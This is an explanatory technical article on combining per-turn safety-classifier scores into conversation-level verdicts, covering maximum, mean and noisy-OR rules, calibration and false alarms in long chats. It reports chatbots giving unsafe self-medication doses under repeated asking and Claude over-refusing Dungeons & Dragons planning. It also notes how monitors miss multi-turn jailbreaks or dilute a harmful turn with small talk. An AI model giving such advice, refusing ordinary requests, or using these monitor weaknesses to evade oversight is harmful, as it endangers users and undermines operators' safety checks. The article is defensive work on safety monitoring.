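# Aggregating per-turn safety scores over multi-turn conversations

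## Turn scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a program that estimates how likely it is that text exchanged between a user and an AI system is unsafe, for instance because the user asks for something harmful or the system supplies it. Many of these classifiers score each turn separately, but the people who run them often have to make a decision about a whole conversation. An aggregation rule is a function that combines the turn scores into one conversation score, for example by taking the largest score or the average. The choice of rule determines which harmful conversations are missed and which harmless ones are flagged.

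"Turn" has no settled meaning in this field. It can mean one message, or one user message with its reply. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) counts every message from either side as a turn. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) scores only the user's messages, in chats about mental health. An exchange of twenty messages can therefore have twenty turns by one count and ten by the other.

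### From text to score to decision

Most current guard models are themselves language models. The operator supplies the text with an instruction, and the model's next word is the verdict, typically "safe" or "unsafe". To get a number out of this, as Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, explain, one takes the raw values $z$ that the model computes for the two label words and rescales them so that they sum to one:

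$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

The result $s$ is the turn score, a number from 0 to 1, where higher means more likely unsafe.

A turn's safety score may describe the prompt or the response, depending on the question the classifier is given. A harmful request that the system refuses is an unsafe prompt with a safe response, and some classifiers don't separate the two judgments reliably. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one, and had several guard models judge only the response. The verdicts should not have changed, because the responses were the same. But the share of "unsafe" verdicts from the guard model Qwen3Guard rose by 42 percentage points when the prompt was unsafe. The share hardly changed for two models that use separate instructions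 for prompts and responses.

An isolated score is based on a single turn. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), for example, a language model rated each exchange between user and chatbot independently. A contextual score also takes into account the conversation before the turn, as with the classifiers of Farinhas and colleagues, and can reflect harm that isn't visible in any single turn.

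Developers must still decide what to do with the conversation. One option is to intervene. Anthropic runs classifiers on every user request to its Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models, and another model may answer most of the requests they block. On Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic, such a fallback can switch the conversation to a less capable model. Another option is to refer the case to someone else. *UniGuard* (2026) tests a policy under which the classifier decides alone only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise passes the case to a human or a stronger model. A human reviewer will usually want to read the whole conversation, not just the turn.

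Researchers also aggregate per-turn results when they report how often a model fails. *TAF-MED* (2026), a three-turn test of whether models keep refusing users who say they intend to treat themselves, reports both the share of responses that are unsafe at each turn and the share of dialogues with an unsafe response at any turn. The second figure can be much higher than the first. If 10% of responses are unsafe at each of the three turns, the share of unsafe dialogues is 10% if the same dialogues fail at every turn and 30% if no dialogue fails more than once.

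### Counting the errors

A classifier flags anything that scores at or above its threshold. Hu and colleagues trained a detector that gives a whole conversation one score, and tested it with a threshold of 0.5 on 5,856 jailbreaks and 8,182 safe conversations. A jailbreak is a conversation in which a user tries to manipulate the system into producing what it should refuse. Some of the source datasets count attempts, others count only successes, and Hu and colleagues follow each dataset's own definition. The counts below are calculated from their published rates and rounded to whole conversations.

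| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5,391 | 465 | 5,856 |
| Safe | 231 | 7,951 | 8,182 |
| Total | 5,622 | 8,416 | 14,038 |

The two kinds of error are the 465 misses (false negatives) and the 231 false alarms (false positives). Four ratios describe the table:

- Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags: 5,391 of 5,856, or 92.1%.
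- The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that it flags: 231 of 8,182, or 2.8%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact unsafe: 5,391 of 5,622, or 95.9%.
- The base rate is the share of all items that are unsafe: 5,856 of 14,038, or 41.7%.

Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so it tends to increase both recall and false positives. How many more false positives it produces depends on the classifier. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes a guard that re-scores an answer after each sentence and cuts it off once the score reaches the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers and 28.5% of harmless ones before they finished. Operators sometimes knowingly accept more false positives, at least for a while. In June, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might encounter more of them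 as the company refined its classifiers against new threats.

Precision needs more care than the other ratios because it depends on the base rate. Recall uses only the unsafe row of the table and the false-positive rate only the safe row, so neither changes if one adds more safe conversations of the same sort. Precision uses both rows, so it would fall. On this benchmark, where two in five conversations are jailbreaks, precision is 95.9%. If the same detector, with the same recall and false-positive rate, ran on 10,000 conversations of which 100 were unsafe, it would catch about 92 of them and raise about 280 false alarms, for a precision of roughly 25%. Precision on the benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how much of a reviewer's queue would be unsafe on ordinary traffic.

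Base rates and false alarm rates both depend on whether they are measured per turn or per conversation, so either is close to useless without its unit. In the test set of Farinhas and colleagues, where clinical psychologists labelled 1,134 user messages from 67 conversations, 3.7% of the messages are unsafe but 25.4% of the conversations contain an unsafe message. False alarms are also more frequent per conversation than per turn, and the gap widens as conversations get longer.

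All these figures use a single threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls from 1 to 0, and the table above gives one point on it. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and random scores would give 0.5. The detector of Hu and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.987.

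AUROC is convenient, but it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Farinhas and colleagues therefore also report the false-positive rate per turn at fixed recall, since catching half of suicidal users isn't enough for a service that watches for them. Of the existing classifiers they tested, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B has a better AUROC than Llama Guard 3 1B (0.795 against 0.740), but at 90% recall it flags 82.2% of safe turns, compared with 71.3% for the Llama model. At the top of the table, their own 8B model and Llama Guard 3 8B differ by only 0.012 in AUROC, but their false-positive rates at 90% recall are 3.1% and 6.6%. I would not rely heavily on the exact values, because only 42 of the 1,134 turns (3.7%) are unsafe, so a single turn changes recall by more than two percentage points.

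### Whether a score is a probability

A turn score of 0.8 looks like an 80% chance that the turn is unsafe. It is one only if the classifier is calibrated, which means that among all the turns with a score of 0.8, 80% really are unsafe, and likewise for every other value. Liu and colleagues state the condition for the predicted label $\hat{y}$, the true label $y$ and the model's confidence $\hat{p}$ in its prediction: $P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p$ for every $p$ between 0 and 1. With a finite sample one can't check every value, so the usual measure, the expected calibration error or ECE, sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

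$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If a bin holds half of all predictions, with a mean confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.80, it contributes 0.085.

A classifier can rank well without being well calibrated. Squaring every score preserves the order, and therefore the ROC curve and AUROC, but it changes 0.9 to 0.81 and 0.5 to 0.25. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) compares several moderation models on one dataset. Qwen3Guard and PCA-Ridge rank almost equally well there (AUROC 0.950 and 0.946), but their calibration errors are 8.5% and 4.2%.

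Many classifier scores are poorly calibrated, mostly through overconfidence. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve datasets. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses, and several models put most of their predictions above 90% confidence. Newer models still have this problem. Across the thirteen that Lek and colleagues compared, the average error ranges from 8.75%, for the model they built themselves, to 25.77%. A model's error also varies between datasets, so it can't be measured once and corrected for. The largest Qwen3Guard has an error of 3.2% on one of their datasets and 26.9% on another.

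Some miscalibration is easy to repair. Temperature scaling, which divides the value behind each score by one constant, reduces the calibration error of Na's guard from 4.3% to 1.5%. But it keeps the scores in the same order and can't separate tied scores. In the same paper, a guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict puts 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so there are almost no scores in between for a threshold to separate. When Na allowed false positives on only 1% of safe items, this guard kept about a tenth of its recall.

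Picking out the largest of ten turn scores requires only that their order be right. An average also depends on the distances between them, which miscalibration distorts.

### Four conversations

Four invented conversations, each of ten turns with isolated scores, are enough to show how the rules come apart.

| | Truth | Turn scores | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | unsafe | nine at 0.05, one at 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.135 |
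| B | unsafe | ten at 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | safe | ten at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| D | safe | nine at 0.05, one at 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.13 |

Conversation A is an ordinary chat except for one plainly harmful turn. In B, ten slightly suspicious turns add up to something harmful, though no single turn is conclusive. C is unremarkable. D is collaborative fiction in which the classifier has mislabeled one violent line as a real intention.

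With the maximum and a threshold of 0.5, the rule catches A and clears C, but misses B and wrongly flags D. With the mean and a threshold of 0.3, it catches B and clears C and D, but misses A because nine good turns offset its one bad turn. No threshold on the maximum can both catch B and clear D. Catching B requires a threshold of 0.40 or lower, which still flags D, while clearing D requires a threshold above 0.85, which misses B.

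B also shows why calibration matters, since a score of 0.40 is hard to interpret without it. If 0.40 were a true probability for turns in conversations like this one, ten such turns would contain four unsafe ones on average, and letting B pass would be hard to defend. If this classifier just tends to give 0.40 to anything about chemistry or knives, B's scores are weak evidence.

A and D pose a different problem, because the mistake in D is already in the turn score before aggregation begins. A threshold on the mean, such as 0.132, sorts all four conversations correctly, but only because the misread turn in D happens to score 0.05 less than the harmful turn in A. If the classifier had given both turns 0.90, the two conversations would contain the same scores, and a rule that uses only the scores could get both right only by luck in where the high score falls.

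Mistakes like the one in D are fairly common. In tests by Lek and colleagues, the guard model WildGuard had a per-turn false-positive rate of 23% on harmless prompts with alarming surface features, such as "how to kill a mosquito". *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that sometimes flags text as endorsing harm when it only mentions a sensitive subject. The paper also finds that a notable portion of the apparent false positives come from debatable reference labels, so the measured rate probably overstates the real one.

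Deployed systems have had the problem too. *Clio* (2024), which describes a tool Anthropic uses to find patterns across many conversations, lists both over-triggering and under-triggering among the faults the tool found in the company's safety classifiers. Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* describes a case similar to D, in which Dungeons & Dragons players asked Claude to help them plan their attacks, and Claude often mistook this for planning actual violence and refused. Anthropic's trust and safety team refined the classifiers in response.

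## Whether any turn was unsafe, and why the maximum answers it

Conversation A is unsafe because it contains a harmful turn, while conversation B is harmful only as a whole. The maximum catches A and misses B, so whether it is a good rule depends on what the operator means by an unsafe conversation.

### What "unsafe conversation" can mean

Suppose a user with a dental abscess and a swollen face tells a chatbot they will treat it themselves and asks which antibiotic to take. The chatbot refuses and tells them to see a dentist. The user then asks what a friend with the same problem would have been given, and the chatbot names a drug and a dose. After the user's third message, the chatbot withdraws the advice, explains why it was dangerous and urges the user to go to a hospital.

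This conversation is unsafe if a single unsafe turn is enough to make it so. It isn't unsafe if the term means a persistent pattern of harm, since two of the three replies are fine, or if only the end of the conversation counts. In some conversations, each turn is harmless but together they give the user something dangerous. Here, the dose in the second reply is harmful enough to make that turn unsafe, although a reader needs the first message to know that the user means to take it.

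The label can also describe what the user attempted, regardless of how the chatbot replied. This user wanted medication advice from the start, so a label for attempts would apply even if the chatbot had refused every time. A label for successful attempts applies only because of the second reply.

Results can depend on which of these two labels a dataset uses. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) ran an automated attack that works towards its goal over several turns, using 200 harmful objectives. The attack succeeded 149 times, and the other 51 runs crashed, leaving only the original blunt request on record. When the detector scored each user message separately, its AUROC on the successful attacks was 0.50, no better than chance. Including the crashed runs raised it to 0.59. They left those runs out of their main results because a blunt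 single-message request is easy to spot and isn't the kind of attack they were studying.

*TAF-MED* shows how much the choice of meaning can matter. It consists of 500 scenarios much like the abscess case, all reviewed by two physicians. In each scenario, the user makes a request and then asks for the same help twice more in a different form, for example as a hypothetical or as a question about what other patients take. The user's messages are fixed in advance, so every model receives the same ones. Eight models produced 4,000 conversations of three turns each, where a turn is a user message with its reply.

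GPT-4o then labelled every reply as safe, leaky or unsafe, after reading the conversation up to that point. An unsafe reply helps the user self-treat by recommending or confirming a drug, giving a dose, suggesting a substitute or helping the user obtain one. A leaky reply discloses relevant drug information without doing any of these things. The paper lists how often each of the 27 possible label sequences occurred, so one can count unsafe conversations under several definitions of the term.

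| Meaning of "unsafe conversation" | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The user seeks what the model should withhold | 4,000 | 100% |
| At least one reply is unsafe | 2,864 | 71.6% |
| The last reply is unsafe | 2,122 | 53.1% |
| At least two replies are unsafe | 2,014 | 50.4% |
| All three replies are unsafe | 819 | 20.5% |

Which model ranks worst depends on how many unsafe replies a conversation must contain to count as unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave at least one unsafe reply in 486 of its 500 conversations, more than any other model. But it gave three unsafe replies in 121 conversations, compared with 255 for Llama 4 Maverick.

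Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe reply at the second turn, 495 had a safe one at the third. *TAF-MED* still counts these as failures because the user already has the guidance. That seems right when the guidance is a dose the user has said they will take. Some of the 495 may differ from the abscess conversation, because a plain refusal of the third question also counts as safe but leaves the earlier advice standing. The study also does not measure whether users would act on the advice, so it is unclear how much harm a real correction would prevent.

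*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats corrections differently. This benchmark tests 13 models on 100 four-turn conversations about matters such as secret spending on livestreams or meeting strangers. A judge model reads each complete conversation and gives it one score, from −2 for clearly enabling the risk to +2 for a safe and helpful response. Warnings don't cancel unsafe help the model has already given. A later correction does affect the score, but a model that keeps enabling the risk can still score below zero. The abscess conversation, which is certain to fail under *TAF-MED*, might therefore avoid a negative score here.

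Such a score can reflect things that a list of turn labels leaves out, such as how thorough the correction was. It is also harder to check. In an audit by Wang and colleagues, one human annotator gave the same score as the judge for 73.3% of 150 items, 50 of which were whole conversations. The judge was harsher in 38 of the 40 disagreements. The two physicians who labelled a sample for *TAF-MED* agreed about whether any reply was unsafe for 97.0% of conversations. Part of this difference comes from the scales, since raters agree more often on a yes-or-no question than on five levels.

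The any-turn label suits harms that a single reply can do, such as by giving a dose or a set of instructions. It is much less suited to harms like emotional dependence on a chatbot, which consist of a pattern across turns.

### From the any-turn label to the maximum

Assume now that the operator does want to know whether any turn was unsafe. Let $y_t$ be the true label of turn $t$, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The conversation's label $Y$ is then 1 if at least one of the turn labels is 1, which is a logical OR, and for zeros and ones an OR is the same thing as a maximum:

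$$Y = y_1 \lor y_2 \lor \dots \lor y_n = \max_t y_t$$

*TAF-MED* defines its any-turn outcome as an OR over the turn labels. This step requires no estimation, so if the turn labels are correct, the maximum gives the correct conversation label, regardless of how long the conversation is or where the unsafe turn falls.

A classifier supplies scores $s_t$ instead of true labels, and the operator applies a threshold $\tau$. The largest score reaches the threshold exactly when at least one score does:

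$$\max_t s_t \ge \tau \iff s_t \ge \tau \text{ for at least one } t$$

Flagging a conversation as soon as one turn looks unsafe is equivalent to applying a threshold to the maximum score, provided every turn has the same threshold. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) tests this rule, among others, on 2,400 conversations, scoring each turn separately and flagging the conversation if any turn is classified as malicious. An operator who sets a stricter threshold for replies than for user messages would have to subtract each turn's threshold from its score and take the largest difference.

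Sheta and colleagues use a detector that scores overlapping windows of one or more user messages, and they give the conversation the largest window score. They describe this as a logical OR and say that it matches a deployment in which a single successful jailbreak turn counts as a failure. The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't quite fit their detector, which reads only the user's messages and runs before the model replies. The detector can find a message that looks like an attack, but it can't determine whether the attack succeeds, because that depends on the reply.

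Safe turns can't lower the maximum, because adding a number to a list never makes its largest element smaller. If the user in conversation A chats innocently for another ninety turns, the maximum is still 0.90, whereas the mean falls from 0.135 to about 0.06. An attacker therefore can't hide a harmful turn by adding small talk. But the maximum also can't fall when later turns suggest that a flagged turn was harmless, so conversation D stays flagged even if the user goes on to write three more chapters and a cast list.

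This protection covers only turns that the classifier scores separately. If several turns share a window, safe text can still weaken the score of the unsafe text next to it, and taking the maximum afterwards can't restore the lost signal. In tests against real conversations, Sheta and colleagues got the best results with windows of a single user message. They attribute the worse results of longer windows to the safe turns inside them.

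The maximum also works during a live conversation. The program only has to store the highest score so far and compare each new score with it. A conversation that crosses the threshold at turn 4 will still be above it at turn 40, so the decision never changes back, as it can under some other rules. If conversation A had opened with its harmful turn, its running mean would have started at 0.90 and ended at 0.135, so the live alarm and the final verdict would differ. The same can happen with the detector of Hu and colleagues, which scores the whole conversation so far after each turn. They define an early alert as the first turn at which this score reaches the threshold, but base the final decision on the last score alone.

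Finally, the maximum identifies the turn that set the conversation's score. A reviewer who opens conversation A can go straight to the message that scored 0.90. A model that classifies the conversation as a whole doesn't automatically identify a turn. The detector in *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) combines its representations of the turns into one representation of the conversation, classifies that, and uses a separate small network to locate the responsible turns. The maximum needs no extra network, but the location it gives is only as reliable as the scores. It also doesn't help a reviewer find a turn in conversation B, where all ten turns tie at 0.40.

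### The same problem in multiple-instance learning

The any-turn label has a long history in multiple-instance learning, where training examples come in "bags" of instances and only the bag has a label. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011) credits Dietterich and colleagues with introducing the problem and illustrates it with molecules. A molecule can take many shapes, and it counts as positive if at least one of them binds to the target. *Robust Multi-instance Learning with Stable Instances* (2019) states the field's standard assumption as a Boolean OR, meaning that a bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is. If the conversation is the bag and the turns are the instances, this is the any-turn label. Unlike in multiple-instance learning, a safety operator usually already has a trained turn classifier and only needs a way to combine the turn scores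 into a conversation score.

*Multiple Instance Learning*, a survey by Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), calls a positive instance a "witness" and notes that finding one in each positive bag is enough. A classifier could miss nine of ten harmful turns and still judge the conversation correctly. In a negative bag, however, a single false positive makes the whole bag wrong. In the survey's extreme case, a classifier that errs on 1% of the instances in every negative bag gets 99% of the negative instances right but every negative bag wrong.

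Both effects appear on a small scale in the 400 conversations that physicians labelled for *TAF-MED*, with GPT-4o's labels as the predictions. The figures follow from the published agreement rates and counts. GPT-4o recognized 531 of 582 unsafe replies (91.2%) and 260 of 282 conversations with an unsafe reply (92.2%). It wrongly called 10 of the 618 other replies (1.6%) and 4 of the 118 other conversations (3.4%) unsafe. The conversation-level errors came from GPT-4o's labels for individual replies, not from the OR, and the false-positive rate roughly doubled even though these conversations have only three turns.

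Carbonneau and colleagues use the term "collective assumption" for problems that the standard assumption doesn't fit. Two of their examples come from image recognition. A traffic jam takes many cars. A picture of a beach has to contain both sand and water, since sand alone could be a desert and water alone could be the sea. A persistent pattern of mildly harmful replies is like the traffic jam, and replies that are harmful only in combination are like the beach. Safety researchers use collective assumptions too. *Safe responses matter* (2026) treats the tokens of a single response (roughly, words or parts of words) as the instances, and counts the response as harmful when enough of them carry harmful signals.

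Even when the standard assumption holds, the maximum is the right function of the true labels but not necessarily the best function of uncertain scores. According to the survey, Foulds and Frank found that algorithms built on a collective assumption also do well on data that fit the standard one. *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018), which is about detecting sounds in recordings, remarks that averaging "appears to defy" the standard assumption, yet an earlier study had found that averaging performed better than the maximum. That result doesn't carry over directly to an operator with a finished classifier, because in that setting the aggregation rule also shapes the classifier's training, where the maximum has the drawback that only one moment in each recording receives an error signal.

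### If the scores are probabilities

To see how large this gap is, suppose that the turn scores are correct probabilities, and write $p_t$ for the probability that turn $t$ is unsafe. The probability that at least one turn is unsafe then lies between two limits:

$$\max_t p_t \;\le\; P(\text{some turn is unsafe}) \;\le\; \min\Bigl(1, \sum_t p_t\Bigr)$$

The lower limit holds because the conversation is unsafe whenever its most suspicious turn is, and possibly in other cases too. The upper limit holds because adding the probabilities counts every unsafe case at least once, and cases with several unsafe turns more than once. Neither limit requires an assumption about how the turns are related. The true value equals the maximum if the other turns are unsafe only when the most suspicious one is, and it equals the sum if no two turns are ever unsafe together.

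Without the cap at 1, the sum is the expected number of unsafe turns. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to withstand multi-turn attacks, defines a conversation's risk this way. The expected number can be well above 1. The *TAF-MED* models produced 5,697 unsafe replies in 4,000 conversations, an average of 1.42 per conversation.

To get a single value between the limits, one needs to know how the turns depend on each other. The simplest assumption is that they don't. All turns are then safe with probability $\prod_t (1-p_t)$, and the probability of at least one unsafe turn is what remains:

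$$P(\text{some turn is unsafe}) = 1 - \prod_t (1 - p_t)$$

This rule is called the noisy-OR. For conversation A it gives $1 - 0.95^9 \times 0.10$, or 0.94. The table shows all four conversations.

| | Truth | Maximum (lower limit) | Noisy-OR | Sum, capped at 1 (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | unsafe | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| B | unsafe | 0.40 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| C | safe | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
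| D | safe | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

A and D hardly change, because one turn dominates each of them, but B changes completely. Its ten scores of 0.40 could reflect ten separate doubts or the same doubt ten times, and the scores alone can't be used to tell which. If the doubts are separate, at least one turn is almost certainly unsafe, and the maximum is far too low. If every score reflects the same doubt, such as whether the user is a chemistry student or someone who intends harm, then either all ten turns are unsafe or none is, and 0.40 is the right probability for the whole conversation.

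With a threshold of 0.5, the noisy-OR makes one mistake on the four conversations, the false alarm on D, while the maximum makes two. But the noisy-OR grows with the length of a conversation, even when every turn scores low. In C, an unremarkable conversation whose turns each score 0.05, it reaches 0.40 after ten turns. If C continued in the same way, the noisy-OR would cross the threshold at turn 14 and reach 0.92 by turn 50. Scores of 0.01 per turn would only delay the false alarm until turn 69. The maximum would stay at 0.05 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

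If each turn had an independent 5% chance of being unsafe, more than half of all 14-turn conversations like C would contain an unsafe turn, and the noisy-OR's alarm would be justified. But a score of 0.05 on small talk often just means that the classifier found nothing unsafe, and the true rate may be a hundredth of that. The noisy-OR accumulates this error with every turn, while the maximum's decision at a threshold of 0.5 is unaffected by an error of this size.

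Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, ran into the same problem with speech. They trained networks to recognize the sounds of English, using labels that listed which sounds occurred in each utterance but not when. In one utterance of 130 frames (short slices of audio), the noisy-OR network gave a particular vowel a probability of about 0.02 in every frame. The noisy-OR combined these into a probability of 0.93 for the whole utterance, so the vowel counted as present although the network had not detected it in any frame. On the test data, the network trained with the maximum got 40.7% of the sounds wrong, and the one trained with the noisy-OR got 91.5% wrong. They conclude that the noisy-OR is suitable only for small bags (here, utterances with few frames).

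Noisy-OR did better in the paper's second experiment, on traffic noises and warning sounds. When the task was only to identify which sounds a recording contained, the two rules performed about equally well, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 50.1 and 49.6. The noisy-OR network had learned to give scores low enough for the product to come out right. A guard model trained to judge single turns has had no chance to learn this, so the vowel example is the more relevant warning.

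Wang, Li and Metze also blame the independence assumption, since neighbouring frames tend to be right or wrong together. Turns in a conversation also tend to be safe or unsafe together. In the mental-health chats that Farinhas and colleagues labelled, all 42 unsafe messages fall in 17 of the 67 conversations. *TAF-MED* allows a more direct test. Across the eight models, 26.4% of replies are unsafe at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. If the turns were independent, 87.2% of conversations would contain an unsafe reply. The actual share is 71.6%, closer to the lowest possible share given these rates, 63.0%. Each model's share also falls between its own lowest possible value and the value for independent turns. Some of this dependence arises because some scenarios are harder than others, so less of it would remain unexplained if the classifier's scores already reflected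 that difficulty.

The formula doesn't need independence if each turn's probability is conditional on every earlier turn having been safe, because those conditional probabilities always multiply. Li and colleagues show that if the conditional chance of an unsafe turn is at least $p_{\min}$ at every turn, then the chance of at least one unsafe turn in $T$ turns is at least $1-(1-p_{\min})^T$. In *TAF-MED* the conditional chances are 26.4%, 53.8% and 16.5%, and they give the correct 71.6%. The third is much lower than that turn's overall rate of 53.1% because most of the conversations with an unsafe third reply had already failed earlier. But ordinary turn scores don't estimate these conditional chances. Even a classifier that reads the whole history estimates whether the current turn is unsafe without conditioning on every earlier turn having been safe.

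The maximum therefore gives the right decision when the labels are correct, but as a probability it is only a lower bound on the chance that any turn was unsafe. The maximum, the noisy-OR and the capped sum are all equal when every score is 0 or 1. The guard Na tested gave scores at those extremes 99.8% of the time, so for a guard like that, the choice between the three rarely changes a decision. When scores fall in the middle, an operator who shows reviewers 0.40 as the risk of conversation B should label it "at least 0.40", which is correct only if the individual scores are.

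## How false alarms grow with the number of turns

When a conversation's score is the maximum of its per-turn scores, every additional turn gives the classifier another chance to raise a false alarm. In conversation D, the classifier misread one line of fiction, and that was enough to flag the whole story. A longer story would contain more lines to misread.

### The false-alarm formula

Take a conversation of $n$ turns, all of them safe, and a classifier that wrongly flags each safe turn with probability $a$, its per-turn false-positive rate. Assume for now that its errors at different turns are independent. The maximum clears the conversation only if every turn stays below the threshold, which happens with probability $(1-a)^n$, so the conversation-level false-positive rate is

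$$F = 1 - (1-a)^n$$

This is the noisy-OR formula with the classifier's error rate in place of the probability of harm.

| Per-turn false-positive rate | 5 turns | 17 turns | 50 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 15.7% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 3% | 14.1% | 40.4% | 78.2% | 95.2% |

At first $F$ is close to $na$. For five turns at a per-turn rate of 1%, $F$ is 4.9% and $na$ is 5%. $F$ then grows more slowly than $na$, because a conversation with two false alarms still counts only once. It reaches 50% after about $0.69/a$ turns, which is 69 turns at a rate of 1% and 23 turns at 3%.

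Conversations of that length are common in some settings. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) analysed 202 conversations between five German speakers and four chatbots. The median conversation had about 36 turns and the longest had 507, counting a user message and its reply as one turn. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per turn, the formula gives a 30% chance of at least one false alarm in the median conversation and a 99.4% chance in the longest.

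### Why the highest score rises

The same effect appears in the scores before anyone chooses a threshold. Suppose the value behind each safe turn's score is a constant plus independent, normally distributed noise. The noise in a single turn averages zero, but the largest of ten noise terms averages about 1.5 standard deviations, and the largest of a hundred about 2.5. A long, harmless conversation therefore tends to have a higher maximum score than a short one, even though none of its turns is more suspicious.

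A threshold two standard deviations above the average score for safe turns flags 2.3% of safe turns, 21% of safe ten-turn conversations, and 90% of safe hundred-turn conversations.

In this model, raising the threshold by one standard deviation offsets the increase in false alarms from ten turns to a hundred. This may not work as well for real classifiers. If a guard model occasionally gives a question about killing mosquitoes a score of 0.99, a slightly higher threshold won't remove the error.

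The upward drift can also inflate a detector's measured performance on a benchmark where the conversations it should flag have more turns than the others. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) point out that in CoSafe, a collection of multi-turn attacks, every conversation they wanted a detector to flag has three user turns and every other conversation has one, so the turn count alone separates the two groups perfectly. Under the maximum, even a classifier that produced random scores would reach an AUROC of 0.75, because the largest of three random scores beats a single random score three times out of four. In their own benchmark, both kinds of conversation have eight user turns.

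### What the formula implies for mental-health chats

MindGuard, the classifier that Farinhas and colleagues built for mental-health support, has a low per-turn error rate and runs in long conversations. For the test set, ten licensed psychologists played patients in chats with a therapy chatbot, acting out low-risk and high-risk versions of each patient. They wrote at least ten messages per chat. The 67 conversations average about 17 user messages, each counted as one turn.

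The 8B version's false-positive rate of 3.1% at 90% recall is per turn, and neither the paper nor its appendices report how many safe conversations this version would flag. A second experiment uses 725 whole conversations, but a simulated patient brings up a crisis in every one, so it can't measure false alarms on safe conversations. The last column below is therefore calculated from the formula, assuming 17 safe turns per conversation and independent errors.

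| Classifier | Recall per turn | False positives per turn (reported) | False positives per conversation (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 90% | 3.1% | 41% |
| MindGuard 8B | 95% | 5.4% | 61% |
| MindGuard 4B | 90% | 4.1% | 51% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90% | 6.6% | 69% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 90% | 8.4% | 77% |

The best classifier in the comparison would thus flag two in five harmless conversations. MindGuard's advantage over the others also looks smaller when measured per conversation. Llama Guard 3 8B makes about twice as many errors per turn as MindGuard but flags only 1.7 times as many harmless conversations, because many of its extra errors occur in conversations it has already flagged.

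The published counts also limit what the real share of safe conversations with at least one false alarm could be. Using its own safe-or-unsafe verdicts without a chosen threshold, the 8B model wrongly flagged 32 of 1,092 safe turns and caught 37 of 42 unsafe ones. The test set has 50 conversations with no unsafe turn. The share of these with a false alarm would be 64% if all 32 false alarms fell in different safe conversations, and zero if they all fell on safe turns in the 17 unsafe conversations. If errors were independent, the expected share would be about 40%, or 20 of the 50. Farinhas and colleagues have released the models and the test set, so a direct count is possible.

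### Precision when harm is rare

A quarter of the conversations in this test set are unsafe because the psychologists deliberately included high-risk patients. The share is probably much smaller in ordinary traffic. Bentley and colleagues (2026, *JMIR AI*) cite an OpenAI estimate that roughly 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT. That is well under 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

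Suppose that 1% of conversations are unsafe and that the maximum rule catches 90% of them. Among 10,000 conversations of 17 turns, it catches 90 of the 100 unsafe ones. With a false-positive rate of 41% per conversation, it also flags about 4,100 of the 9,900 safe ones. Precision is then about 2%, so reviewers open about 47 flagged conversations for each unsafe one. Catching all 100 unsafe conversations would raise precision to only 2.4%.

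An operator who mistook the 3.1% for a rate per conversation would expect about 310 false alarms, a precision of 23%, and a review queue less than a tenth of its real size.

*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) tests a rule that combines the highest turn score with evidence from the other turns, and reports its errors per conversation. The rule flagged 534 of 588 attack conversations (90.8%) and 121 of 10,066 others (1.2%), so 82% of its alarms were correct. If only 1% of the conversations were attacks, precision would fall to about 43%. That is still some twenty times the precision in the mental-health calculation, at almost the same recall.

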